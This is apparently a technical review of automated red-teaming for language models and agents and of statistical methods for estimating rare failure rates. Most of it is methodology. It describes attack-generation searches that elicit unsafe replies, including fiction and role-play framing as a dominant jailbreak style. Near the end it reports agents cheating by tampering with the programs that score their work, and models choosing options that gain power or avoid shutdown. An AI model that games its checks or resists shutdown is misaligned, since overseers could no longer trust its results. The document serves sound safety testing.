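Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a curiosity reward, which is higher for prompts unlike any the generator has written before. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original model, the reward for a prompt is roughly

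reward = toxicity of the reply + λ₁ × novelty of wording + λ₂ × novelty of meaning + λ₃ × randomness

The constants λ weight the terms. A prompt scores lower on novelty of wording when it shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and lower on novelty of meaning when its embedding is close to theirs. The last term rewards the generator for being unpredictable.

Randomness alone helped little. A generator that chooses evenly among 50 known attacks is unpredictable but never writes a new one. In the ablation, the randomness term slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Sampling the generator's words more randomly also increased variety, but much less than the curiosity reward did. This comparison somewhat favours the curiosity reward, because Hong and colleagues measured variety with the same kinds of similarity that the reward was designed to reduce.

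The curious generator found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had given no toxic replies on an earlier benchmark. However, some of the published replies look strange rather than toxic, which suggests that the toxicity classifier made mistakes. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply explaining that a language model cannot realistically become a doctor, and 51% to one claiming that college football is not a real activity. A reward for novelty leads the search towards unusual conversations, where a judge may be less reliable.

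The weight of the novelty reward also needs tuning, since too much weight produces unusual tests that the model passes. *DiveR-CT* (2024) proposes treating failure as a requirement instead of something to maximise. Once a reply is unsafe enough, making it worse adds no reward, so the generator can concentrate on novelty. For an airline agent, a second wrongful cancellation would get no extra reward for involving a more expensive ticket.

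The narrowing also occurs in newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attack generator against a chatbot that was itself learning to refuse successful attacks, and rewarded the generator only for success. By the end of three separate runs, the embeddings of attacks on the same topic were 37% to 39% closer together than at the start. The share of first attempts that succeeded against the original chatbot rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

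Over the same period, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 0% to 63% of successful attacks, although the 0% is based on only 20 successes. The final share differed across the three runs. It was 79% in one and 32% in another, where three other approaches each accounted for 17% to 30%. Part of the measured narrowing comes from attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

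Variety rose by as much as 66% in two of Tava's runs before it fell. A tester who checked for repetition only at the start could have concluded that the generator's output was becoming more varied.

### Keeping the best test in each cell

Quality-diversity search divides possible tests into categories and tries to find a good one in each. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, uses a grid. For an airline agent, the rows could be types of request and the columns types of customer behavior. Each cell keeps only the test that comes closest to making the agent fail, or that causes the most serious failure. A hundred tests in which a customer pleads for a change to a basic economy ticket would then fall in the same cell, and only one would be kept, even if they all made the agent fail.

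*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to attacks on chatbots. Its grid has ten categories of harm, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. The search takes a prompt from one cell and chooses another cell as the target, favouring cells that have only weak attacks so far. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell. A judge then compares the chatbot's replies to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the search keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

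After 2,000 attempts, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. But a full grid can still be very repetitive, because one effective prompt may work in many cells with small changes. The search therefore rejects a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's. Removing this filter raised the success rate to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap in wording among the stored prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

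Another experiment shows why a tester should search again after fixing the failures. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse the attacks from 12 completed grids. The success rate of attacks from three other grids, made against the original model, then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%. The old tests had overstated the improvement, even though the search that produced them was designed for variety.

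*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises keeping only one prompt per cell because this limits variety. It can also make the search lose rare failures. Suppose the cell for cancellations by customers with several requests contains a case of D, in which the agent cancels a partly flown trip after handling another matter. If the search then finds a more obvious fault in the same cell, it will discard the case of D.

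In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into a grid of 625 cells, based on how indirect the prompt was and how much authority the user claimed. They gave each method 15,000 queries and counted how many cells contained a failure.

| Model | MAP-Elites | PAIR, which refines one attack repeatedly | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 370 | 291 | 30 |
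| GPT-OSS-20B | 146 | 73 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed budget is the right basis for this comparison, but the random baseline was weak. On Llama 3, random prompts landed in only 33 of the 625 cells, and 30 of those (91%) contained a failure. MAP-Elites filled 394 cells, and 370 of those (94%) contained a failure. The failure rates are almost equal, so the gap in failing cells comes from MAP-Elites reaching more of the grid. Random prompts written to fit evenly chosen cells might have closed much of that gap. The cells describe how the user asks, so the 370 failing cells could share a few faults in the model.

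The categories in these grids describe single prompts. For agents, *T-MAP* (2026) uses the record of tool calls to guide an evolutionary search. A language model labels each step from one tool to the next as a success or a failure. Given another prompt, a language model also scores the run from level 0, for a refusal or a run without tool calls, to level 3, when the agent has completed the harmful action. These levels let the search detect partial progress, as AFL does when it keeps an input that gets past one more check.

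### The STELLAR-D experiments

Sorokin and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of failure-guided search, diversified search and random testing. Their original tool, STELLAR, searches only for failures. A newer version, STELLAR-D, also rewards differences from earlier failures.

Both tools store a test as a list of features and keep a population of 20 tests. In each round, the search selects parents by comparing small groups of tests and taking the best-scoring one from each. It combines and mutates the parents' features, runs the new tests, and selects which tests to keep. One test ranks above another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. STELLAR-D adds distance from earlier failures as another score, so the search can keep an unusual test that nearly fails as well as a familiar one that fails badly.

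The distance is

distance(x) = smallest distance between x and any test in the archive

A failing test joins the archive only if its distance from the nearest archived failure is greater than 0.2. Suppose the archive contains three failures, at distances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 from a new test. The nearest is at 0.05, which correctly marks the new test as a near copy, although the average distance is 0.28.

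STELLAR-D also replaces some of the worst tests in each round with new ones. It can draw these at random or use greedy repopulation, which draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

The experiments covered five systems: chatbots that receive malicious requests, two in-car navigation assistants, and two assistants that control functions such as windows and seat heating. One navigation assistant and one car-control assistant were industrial systems from BMW. With different language models, this made 18 configurations and more than a million tests. On the safety task with GPT-4o, the results were:

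| Method | Failures in two hours | Failure clusters covered by equal-sized samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 77 | 76% |
| STELLAR | 216 | 58% |
| STELLAR-D with random replacements | 96 | 74% |
| STELLAR-D with greedy repopulation | 114 | 69% |

STELLAR found almost three times as many failures as random testing, but a sample of its failures was much less varied. Rewarding distance recovered most of the variety but reduced the number of failures found by about half.

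The averages for each system show that the safety task was unusually unfavourable to guided search:

| System | Random testing | STELLAR | STELLAR-D, random | STELLAR-D, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Navigation, open-source | 82% | 75% | 84% | 86% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Car control, open-source | 54% | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| Car control, BMW | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
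| Average | 78% | 72% | 77% | 78% |

Greedy repopulation beat random testing on both navigation systems. On BMW's car-control system, every method covered nearly all the clusters, so cluster coverage was of little use for comparing them.

### Variety per failure and modes per budget

These percentages describe equal-sized samples, so they don't show how many failure modes each method finds in two hours.

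For each comparison, Sorokin and colleagues sampled the same number of failures from every method, matching the number found by the least productive one. On the safety task with GPT-4o, this was about 73. Random testing found 77 failures, so its 76% cluster coverage reflects nearly everything it found in two hours. STELLAR found 216, so its 58% coverage reflects only about a third of its failures. A random sample of 73 would have a 44% chance of missing a cluster that contained two of those 216 failures. STELLAR's full set of failures must cover at least as many clusters as the samples do, but the paper does not report how many.

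On the open-source navigation assistant, STELLAR-D with greedy repopulation found more failures than random testing with every model, and equal-sized samples of its failures covered at least as many clusters. So it probably also covered more clusters in total within the two hours.

For STELLAR itself, the closest available evidence comes from the earlier *STELLAR* paper, which reports the share of clusters each method covered and does not mention reducing them to equal samples. If the figures use all the failures, they measure clusters per budget:

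| Task and model | STELLAR | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Safety, Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% |
| Safety, GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| Safety, GPT-5 | 98% | 96% |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-5 | 96% | 87% |
| BMW navigation, GPT-5 | 99% | 96% |

On four of the six safety models, STELLAR covered fewer clusters than random testing, despite finding more failures. It did better with GPT-5, which failed least often on the safety task. With two other models on the open-source navigation assistant, both methods covered every cluster. These results therefore don't show whether failure guidance generally finds more kinds of failure in a fixed time.

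The clusters are only a rough guide to failure modes. In the earlier paper, the researchers grouped failures by the wording of the test. Random testing doesn't favour topics that have already produced failures, so its failures will tend to spread over many topics even if they share one cause. The later paper's embeddings also include the system's reply, which helps, but they still partly reflect the request. STELLAR-D is rewarded for varied requests, so this measure may also overstate the variety of its failure modes.

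A separate analysis in *STELLAR* sorted the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types based on the assistant's replies, which brings the groups closer to real faults. A BMW expert said that earlier testing had never revealed two of them: misunderstanding the name of a place, and showing the user technical text such as a database filter. STELLAR found 83% and 60% of these failures, respectively, and the unguided methods found the rest. The paper takes STELLAR's share as a sign that it is good at finding uncommon failures, although none of the nine types was exclusive to it.

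The later study identified six types of failure in BMW's car-control assistant. The rarest was refusing a harmless request, apparently because the user asked the assistant to "kill the fan". Diversified search should help to find failures like this, but the researchers do not report which method found this one.

The judge's accuracy also affects the comparison. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.79 on safety, 0.71 on the quality of navigation replies, and 0.96 on the quality of car-control replies. For navigation and car control, a program also compared the requested result with the actual one, so the safety results depend most on the judge.

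False alarms can make random testing look more varied than it is. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of roughly 900 random tests, about 36 of the 77 failures on the safety task with GPT-4o would be false. If these were scattered across many topics, they could account for much of the apparent variety. A guided search may instead find many tests that trigger the same mistake by the judge, which would make it look more repetitive. People would need to check a sample of failures from each method to measure these effects.

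### When a known failure leads to a rare one

Guidance from failures helps find a rare mode when a few mutations can turn a common failure into it. For instance, a search might start with a seed from mode A in which a gold member persuades the agent to change a basic economy ticket. If a mutation makes the member ask to cancel an uninsured economy ticket instead, the agent may make the same kind of exception and produce a case of mode C.

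Suppose C still occurs in 1 of 1,000 random tests, but also in 1 of 100 mutations of a suitable seed. The table shows how often each search would find C per run, before the first success:

| Which known failures can lead to C | Seeds chosen in proportion to failures | Equal shares for A and B | Equal shares, plus 20% random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of A | 1 in 110 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 240 |
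| Cases of B | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 240 |
| Neither | Never | Never | 1 in 5,000 |

Random testing finds C in 1 of 1,000 runs in every case. Selecting in proportion to failures finds C about nine times faster than random testing if C is close to A, but slightly slower if C is close to B, because only 9% of runs start from B. Giving A and B equal shares of the runs makes the search five times faster than random testing in both cases. If C is unrelated to either mode, random testing is best, and a search that never runs fresh tests cannot find C.

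If C is two mutations away, the gain depends on keeping the test in between. A search that keeps only failures will discard that test if the agent passes it, just as it would discard "best" in the four-byte example.

Samvelyan and colleagues found some evidence that failures of one kind help to find failures of other kinds. When they searched for trivia questions that a model gets wrong, they compared rewriting stored questions with writing every question from scratch. Rewriting filled 97% of the grid, while writing from scratch filled 90%, and the rewritten questions were also better at making the model fail. When they searched for unsafe replies, confining each mutation to its parent's cell made the search less successful. The cells differ in topic and style, so the experiments show that the search does better when it moves between kinds of test, but not that it reaches faults with different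 causes.

Searching near known failures may also not turn up new ones. Munshi and colleagues found that failing cells often lay next to each other, but on GPT-OSS-20B they were mixed with safe ones, and small changes to a prompt could turn a failure into a pass. In the spacecraft task of the MDPFuzz replication, failures lay close together, but the search still did no better than random testing. A tester can check whether searching near known failures helps by mutating failures of one mode and counting how often the mutated tests fail in a different way.

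## Estimating how rare a failure is and how many remain unfound

After a guided search, a developer still needs to know how often customers will encounter each failure and how many faults the search missed. The search's own totals are unreliable for estimating either.

### Two meanings of "rare"

A failure can be rare because customers seldom encounter it or because it is hard for the search to produce. Perhaps only one airline customer in 10,000 asks to cancel a partly flown trip after asking about something else, but anyone who thinks of this case can write a test for it in a minute.

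A search can also miss failures that real customers trigger. Suppose one customer in 50 pastes in a long email chain, and the agent mistakes an old request in it for a new one. If the simulated customers only write short messages, the search will never find this failure, however long it runs. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fuzzer for ordinary software likewise cannot find bugs in code outside its search space.

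The number of runs a search needed to find a failure is therefore a poor measure of how often the failure occurs in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a search that optimises for a behaviour can find cases too unusual ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by varying the wrong part of the input.

### Why the share of failing tests is not a failure rate

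Suppose half of a search's tests come from a situation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 real uses, and the agent fails there 20% of the time. That situation adds 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points to the search's share of failing tests, but only 0.001 × 20% = 0.02 points to the failure rate in use. If the agent fails 1% of the time everywhere else, it fails in 10.5% of the search's tests but only 1.02% of real uses.

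The failure share in a search's tests can also mislead when comparing versions of the agent. If a developer repairs the fault so that the agent fails in that situation only 1% of the time, the failure share on the same mix of tests falls from 10.5% to 1%, but the failure rate for customers falls only from 1.02% to 1.00%. If the developer instead runs a new search on the repaired agent, the search will probably concentrate on another weakness, so the failure share might not fall at all.

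### Reweighting the tests

Importance sampling corrects for an unrepresentative mix by giving each test a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, fᵢ is 1 if test xᵢ failed and 0 if it passed, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that test in real use, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the tester's program generates it. In the example, with 1,000 tests:

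| Situation | Tests | Failures | Weight (p/q) | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unusual one | 500 | 100 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 500 | 5 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 | 9.99 |

The weighted failures add up to 10.19, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1.02%.

This estimate is right on average but less precise than one from 1,000 random tests. Its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for random testing, because only half the tests went to the ordinary situations where nearly all real failures occur. But the 500 tests of the unusual situation measure its contribution of 0.02 points with a relative standard error of about 9%. Random testing would need about 625,000 runs to match that precision.

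The method fails when the tester does not know q. A program that picks features from a list with fixed probabilities has a known q. To find q for a mutated conversation, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of seed, mutation and wording that could have produced the same text, and those probabilities change after each verdict. p is no easier to find, because nobody knows how likely a real customer is to write a particular message.

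Sorting the finished tests into situations and weighting each situation by its share of real use can still give the wrong failure rate, because the search also chose which tests to write within each situation. If it kept mutating the partly flown trips on which the agent had already erred, the agent might fail 60% of those tests but only 20% of an ordinary sample of such trips. That situation's contribution to the estimate would then be three times too high.

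Very small values of q make the estimate unreliable even when the tester knows them. Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 100 real uses but only 1 in 10,000 tests, which gives it a weight of 100. Most campaigns of 1,000 tests will not include the situation, so it adds nothing to their estimates. In a campaign that does include it, a single failure adds 10 percentage points. If the search can never generate the situation, the estimate omits it, and the tester cannot tell this from the results.

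### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers who test aircraft and cars often have a model of how likely each event is, which testers of conversational agents lack. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses such a model to search for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the other pilot's manoeuvres. It loses reward for each unlikely disturbance, in proportion to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses more reward the farther apart the two aircraft stayed.

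Suppose three disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, cause a collision. The natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to −6.9. A single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores −11.5, so the program ranks the first route to a collision higher, as it is 100 times more likely. This ranking steers the search away from failures that are too unlikely to matter. It does not measure the failure rate, because many unlikely routes can together add up to more risk than the most likely one.

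Accelerated testing of self-driving cars aims to estimate how often they crash. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that simulating it produces almost nothing to learn from, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists sparse rewards among the common problems of reinforcement learning for driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the cars around the one being tested to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They made the training data "dense" by removing uneventful moments and joining the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that this evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic would.

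An invented example shows why it matters to interfere only at critical moments. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in at any given moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in real traffic, and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10. If it does so at only one moment, a run with the cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and a run without it gets 0.9999/0.9 = 1.11. Both weights are easy to work with. If it does so at 100 moments, a run without any cut-in gets a weight of (0.9999/0.9)^100, or about 37,000. Such runs make up 99% of real driving but only about one in 38,000 simulated runs, so the estimate would be useless.

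The same problem recurs at every message in a conversation. A tester who makes a simulated customer slightly more difficult in each of 20 replies changes the weight 20 times. It is safer to change one thing whose odds are known, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and let the rest of the conversation develop as it would in ordinary testing.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

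Another way to study rare failures is to measure how close passing tests came to failing. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that passes once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, which repeated runs can reveal. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each query in a small sample and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger sample.

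If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches, the forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The two constants C and k come from the ten highest values in the sample. Suppose the best query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the best in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a drop of a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it drops by another quarter with every further factor of ten:

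| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small sample of requests to forecast the worst request in a large one. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

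Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a safety decision, and the bell-curve method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest values.

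The same approach can forecast the chance of at least one failure across many queries. For queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when each probability is low. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 99.3%.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This shortcut does not work for agents, whose failures can unfold over a dozen steps with many possible wordings, so the tester has to run each test repeatedly and count failures. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 replies to each. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the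 worst query would succeed more than half the time. At the speed of Sorokin and colleagues' tests, running 1,000 agent tests 100 times each would take about nine days, and a test that fails 1 time in 1,000 would usually show no failures in 100 runs.

Another of their experiments is closer to testing agents, though the model only answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers forecast how likely the model was to choose an option that gained it power or kept it from being shut down, under up to 90,000 system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points. Forecasts can also help to divide a search budget. When the researchers had to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, the forecast picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the model that was better more often would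 have been right 54% of the time.

All of this assumes that the small and large samples come from the same distribution. A guided search cannot supply the small sample, because its worst tests are worse than those of an ordinary sample of the same size. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would also violate the assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study them.

### What a thousand passes rule out

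Sometimes random testing finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 1,000 passes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit is about 0.47%.

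Under this limit, an airline's agent that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail up to 150 times a day if it handles 50,000 conversations a day.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 apparent passes rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. The runs must also be independent draws from real use, and repeats of the same test are not. Suppose a tester runs 100 different tests ten times each, and the agent always fails in a situation that occurs in 1 of 200 conversations. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 tests contains that situation and all 1,000 runs pass. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true failure rate is 0.5%.

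A thousand passes in a guided search may be more reassuring than a thousand random passes, because the search was designed to find failures. But they can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in actual use, since the tests were not sampled from that use.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the total failure rate but does not estimate how many kinds of failure remain unfound. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing. Each input corresponds to one caught insect, and the input's species can be the path it takes through the program or the bug it triggers.

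The most useful of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate. It gives the probability that the next input belongs to a species nobody has seen:

chance of a new species = number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs

This works because the tester can treat any of the n inputs as the newest and compare it with the rest. It would count as a new discovery only if none of the rest belonged to its species, meaning the tester has seen that species exactly once. The share of such inputs in the sample is therefore a good estimate of how often a further input will be new.

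Böhme ran AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimate of one new path in about 142,000 inputs, and AFL took a minute and a half to try that many. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate was one new path in about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes.

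AFL's own display was a worse guide. It shows the time since the last new path, which fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second. Discovery had actually slowed to about a tenth of its earlier rate. During the first day, estimates based on that time sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

AFL found no crashes in the week, but the estimate still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. A crash on a new path would count as a new species, so that chance is at most the chance of a new path. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses "residual risk" for the chance of finding a vulnerability after a campaign that found none.

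*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) stresses that the method is not specific to programs or fuzzers, so a tester can apply it to an agent's failure modes. Suppose 1,000 random runs show six failure modes, which occur 30, 8, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three modes occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new mode is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many species exist in total. With S species seen, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimate for a large sample is

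S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example this gives 6 + 9/2 = 10.5, so four or five modes probably remain. There could be many more, because a hundred modes that each occur once in ten million runs would not appear in this sample.

Both estimates depend heavily on how the tester groups failures. If a reviewer decides that two of the failures seen only once are the same fault, the counts become 30, 8, 2, 2 and 1. The estimated chance of a new mode then falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, and the estimated total number of modes falls from 10.5 to 5.25, which suggests that almost none remain unfound.

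The estimate can also be too high. Of the 1,244 failures that ProbeAgent grouped, 361 were alone in their group. If the 1,244 were a random sample of failures, the formula would predict that 29% of further failures would start a new group. Either the agents have many undiscovered faults, or ProbeAgent puts failures with the same fault into separate groups, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. A judge's random false alarms also raise the estimate, because each one tends to look like a fault that occurred once.

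A tester can treat each distinct sequence of an agent's tool calls as a species. The chance of seeing a new sequence is then not an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, because a wrongful cancellation can use the same calls as a correct one.

### When the search learns from its results

Good–Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a guided search keeps changing the distribution it samples from. Böhme knew this, yet found the estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL on six programs.

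His own JPEG example gives some reason for doubt. After 24 hours, the Chao1 formula gave an estimate of about 107 undiscovered paths, which put AFL's progress at 98%. By the end of the week, AFL had found roughly 300 more paths. Based on the final estimate of 5,408 paths, it had covered about 94% after the first day.

Forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would cover had the same weakness. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. AFL actually covered 83.3%, because it had found a seed that led into a new part of the program. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point.

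*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later concluded that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk of a coverage-guided campaign. When the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the fuzzer may need to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does. The cause, which the paper calls adaptive bias, is that the probability of finding a particular bug rises as the corpus improves.

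The four-byte program shows how this happens. Suppose the fuzzer has tried 100,000 inputs, and the only path it has seen exactly once is the one for "badt". The estimated chance of a new path is 1 in 100,000. But "badt" is now a seed, and 1 in 1,024 of its mutations crashes the program. If half of the fuzzer's next inputs are mutations of that seed, the real chance is 1 in 2,048, about 49 times the estimate.

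A failure-guided search of an agent can also distort the estimate because it mutates each failure it finds, so a failure mode rarely has only one case for long. Suppose a search has found 388 cases of one mode, 9 of a second and 3 of a third. No mode has exactly one case, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new mode is zero, even if the agent has several more faults in areas the search has never reached.

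The estimate can also be too high. If the tester treats each block of code as a species, one input can belong to several species, and Good–Turing then gives the expected number of new species in the next input instead of the chance of finding any. For example, if one input runs 20 blocks that no other input has reached, all 20 count as species seen once, even though they came from a single input. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address this error by accounting for which parts of the code tend to run together. Testers who use a checklist of agent behaviours would have the same problem, because one unusual conversation can tick off several items.

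For agents, the simplest remedy is to apply Good–Turing only to a random sample and keep the guided search's failures out of the count.

### The cost of the next bug

Species that are easy to find turn up early, so each further discovery tends to take more testing. In the JPEG example, AFL had found an estimated 98% of paths after one day and 99.7% after a week.

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the computation needed to find more bugs grows in fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in about half the time, but finding one more bug in the same time may also require twice as many machines. If one machine finds five bugs in a day and each further bug doubles the number of machines needed, finding ten bugs in a day takes 32 machines and finding 15 takes 1,024.

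This follows if bugs become rarer by a roughly constant factor. In the four-mode airline example, each mode is ten times rarer than the one before, so random testing needs ten times as many runs to find it. A particular agent's failures may not follow either the doubling or the tenfold pattern, and Böhme and Falk measured guided fuzzers, not random testing. But their result is a reason not to assume that twice the budget will reveal twice as many faults.

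If a search of 1,000 runs found its last new failure mode at run 400, another 1,000 runs of the same search may well find no others. The money could be better spent on new seeds, a different kind of mutation or an hour with someone who knows the airline's customers, since these change which failures are easy to reach.

### Separate tests for finding and measuring

A tester can avoid most of these problems by using an adaptive search to find failures and a separate sample to measure how often they occur. This sample can be random or fixed, as long as nobody picks its tests based on how this agent performed on them. The failures found by the search should go into a different set, which developers rerun to check that old faults have not come back. If a tester adds 50 known failures to a sample of 1,000 tests with a 1% failure rate, the measured rate rises to 5.7% even though the agent has not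 changed.

The two kinds of testing can still be used together. Suppose a tester learns from the search that the agent sometimes wrongly cancels a partly flown trip when the customer makes an unrelated request. The tester then finds this situation in 12 of 100,000 logged conversations. In new tests of the situation, written without regard to earlier verdicts, the agent makes the mistake 10% of the time. The failure rate in use is then about 0.012% × 10%, or 12 in a million, so an airline with two million conversations a year should expect about 24 such cancellations a year. This estimate rests on only 12 logged cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from 12 to 42, but even that range is much more useful than the number of failures the search found.

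In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes models' results on fixed tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. Each model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data.

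*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Repeats make the result for these 25 scenarios more precise, but they don't show how an agent would behave in a 26th. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, however many times Gray Swan repeats the test. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an agent that never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones.

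The uncertainty is correspondingly large. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This is clearly lower than the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models may be due to chance. The figures also don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them from users' tasks.

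Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models and adapt to the replies, and it uses the successful attacks as a source for its fixed tests. In the November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. Those shares depend on who took part and which attacks they copied from each other, so the competitions are better suited to supplying new attacks than to measuring how often a model fails.
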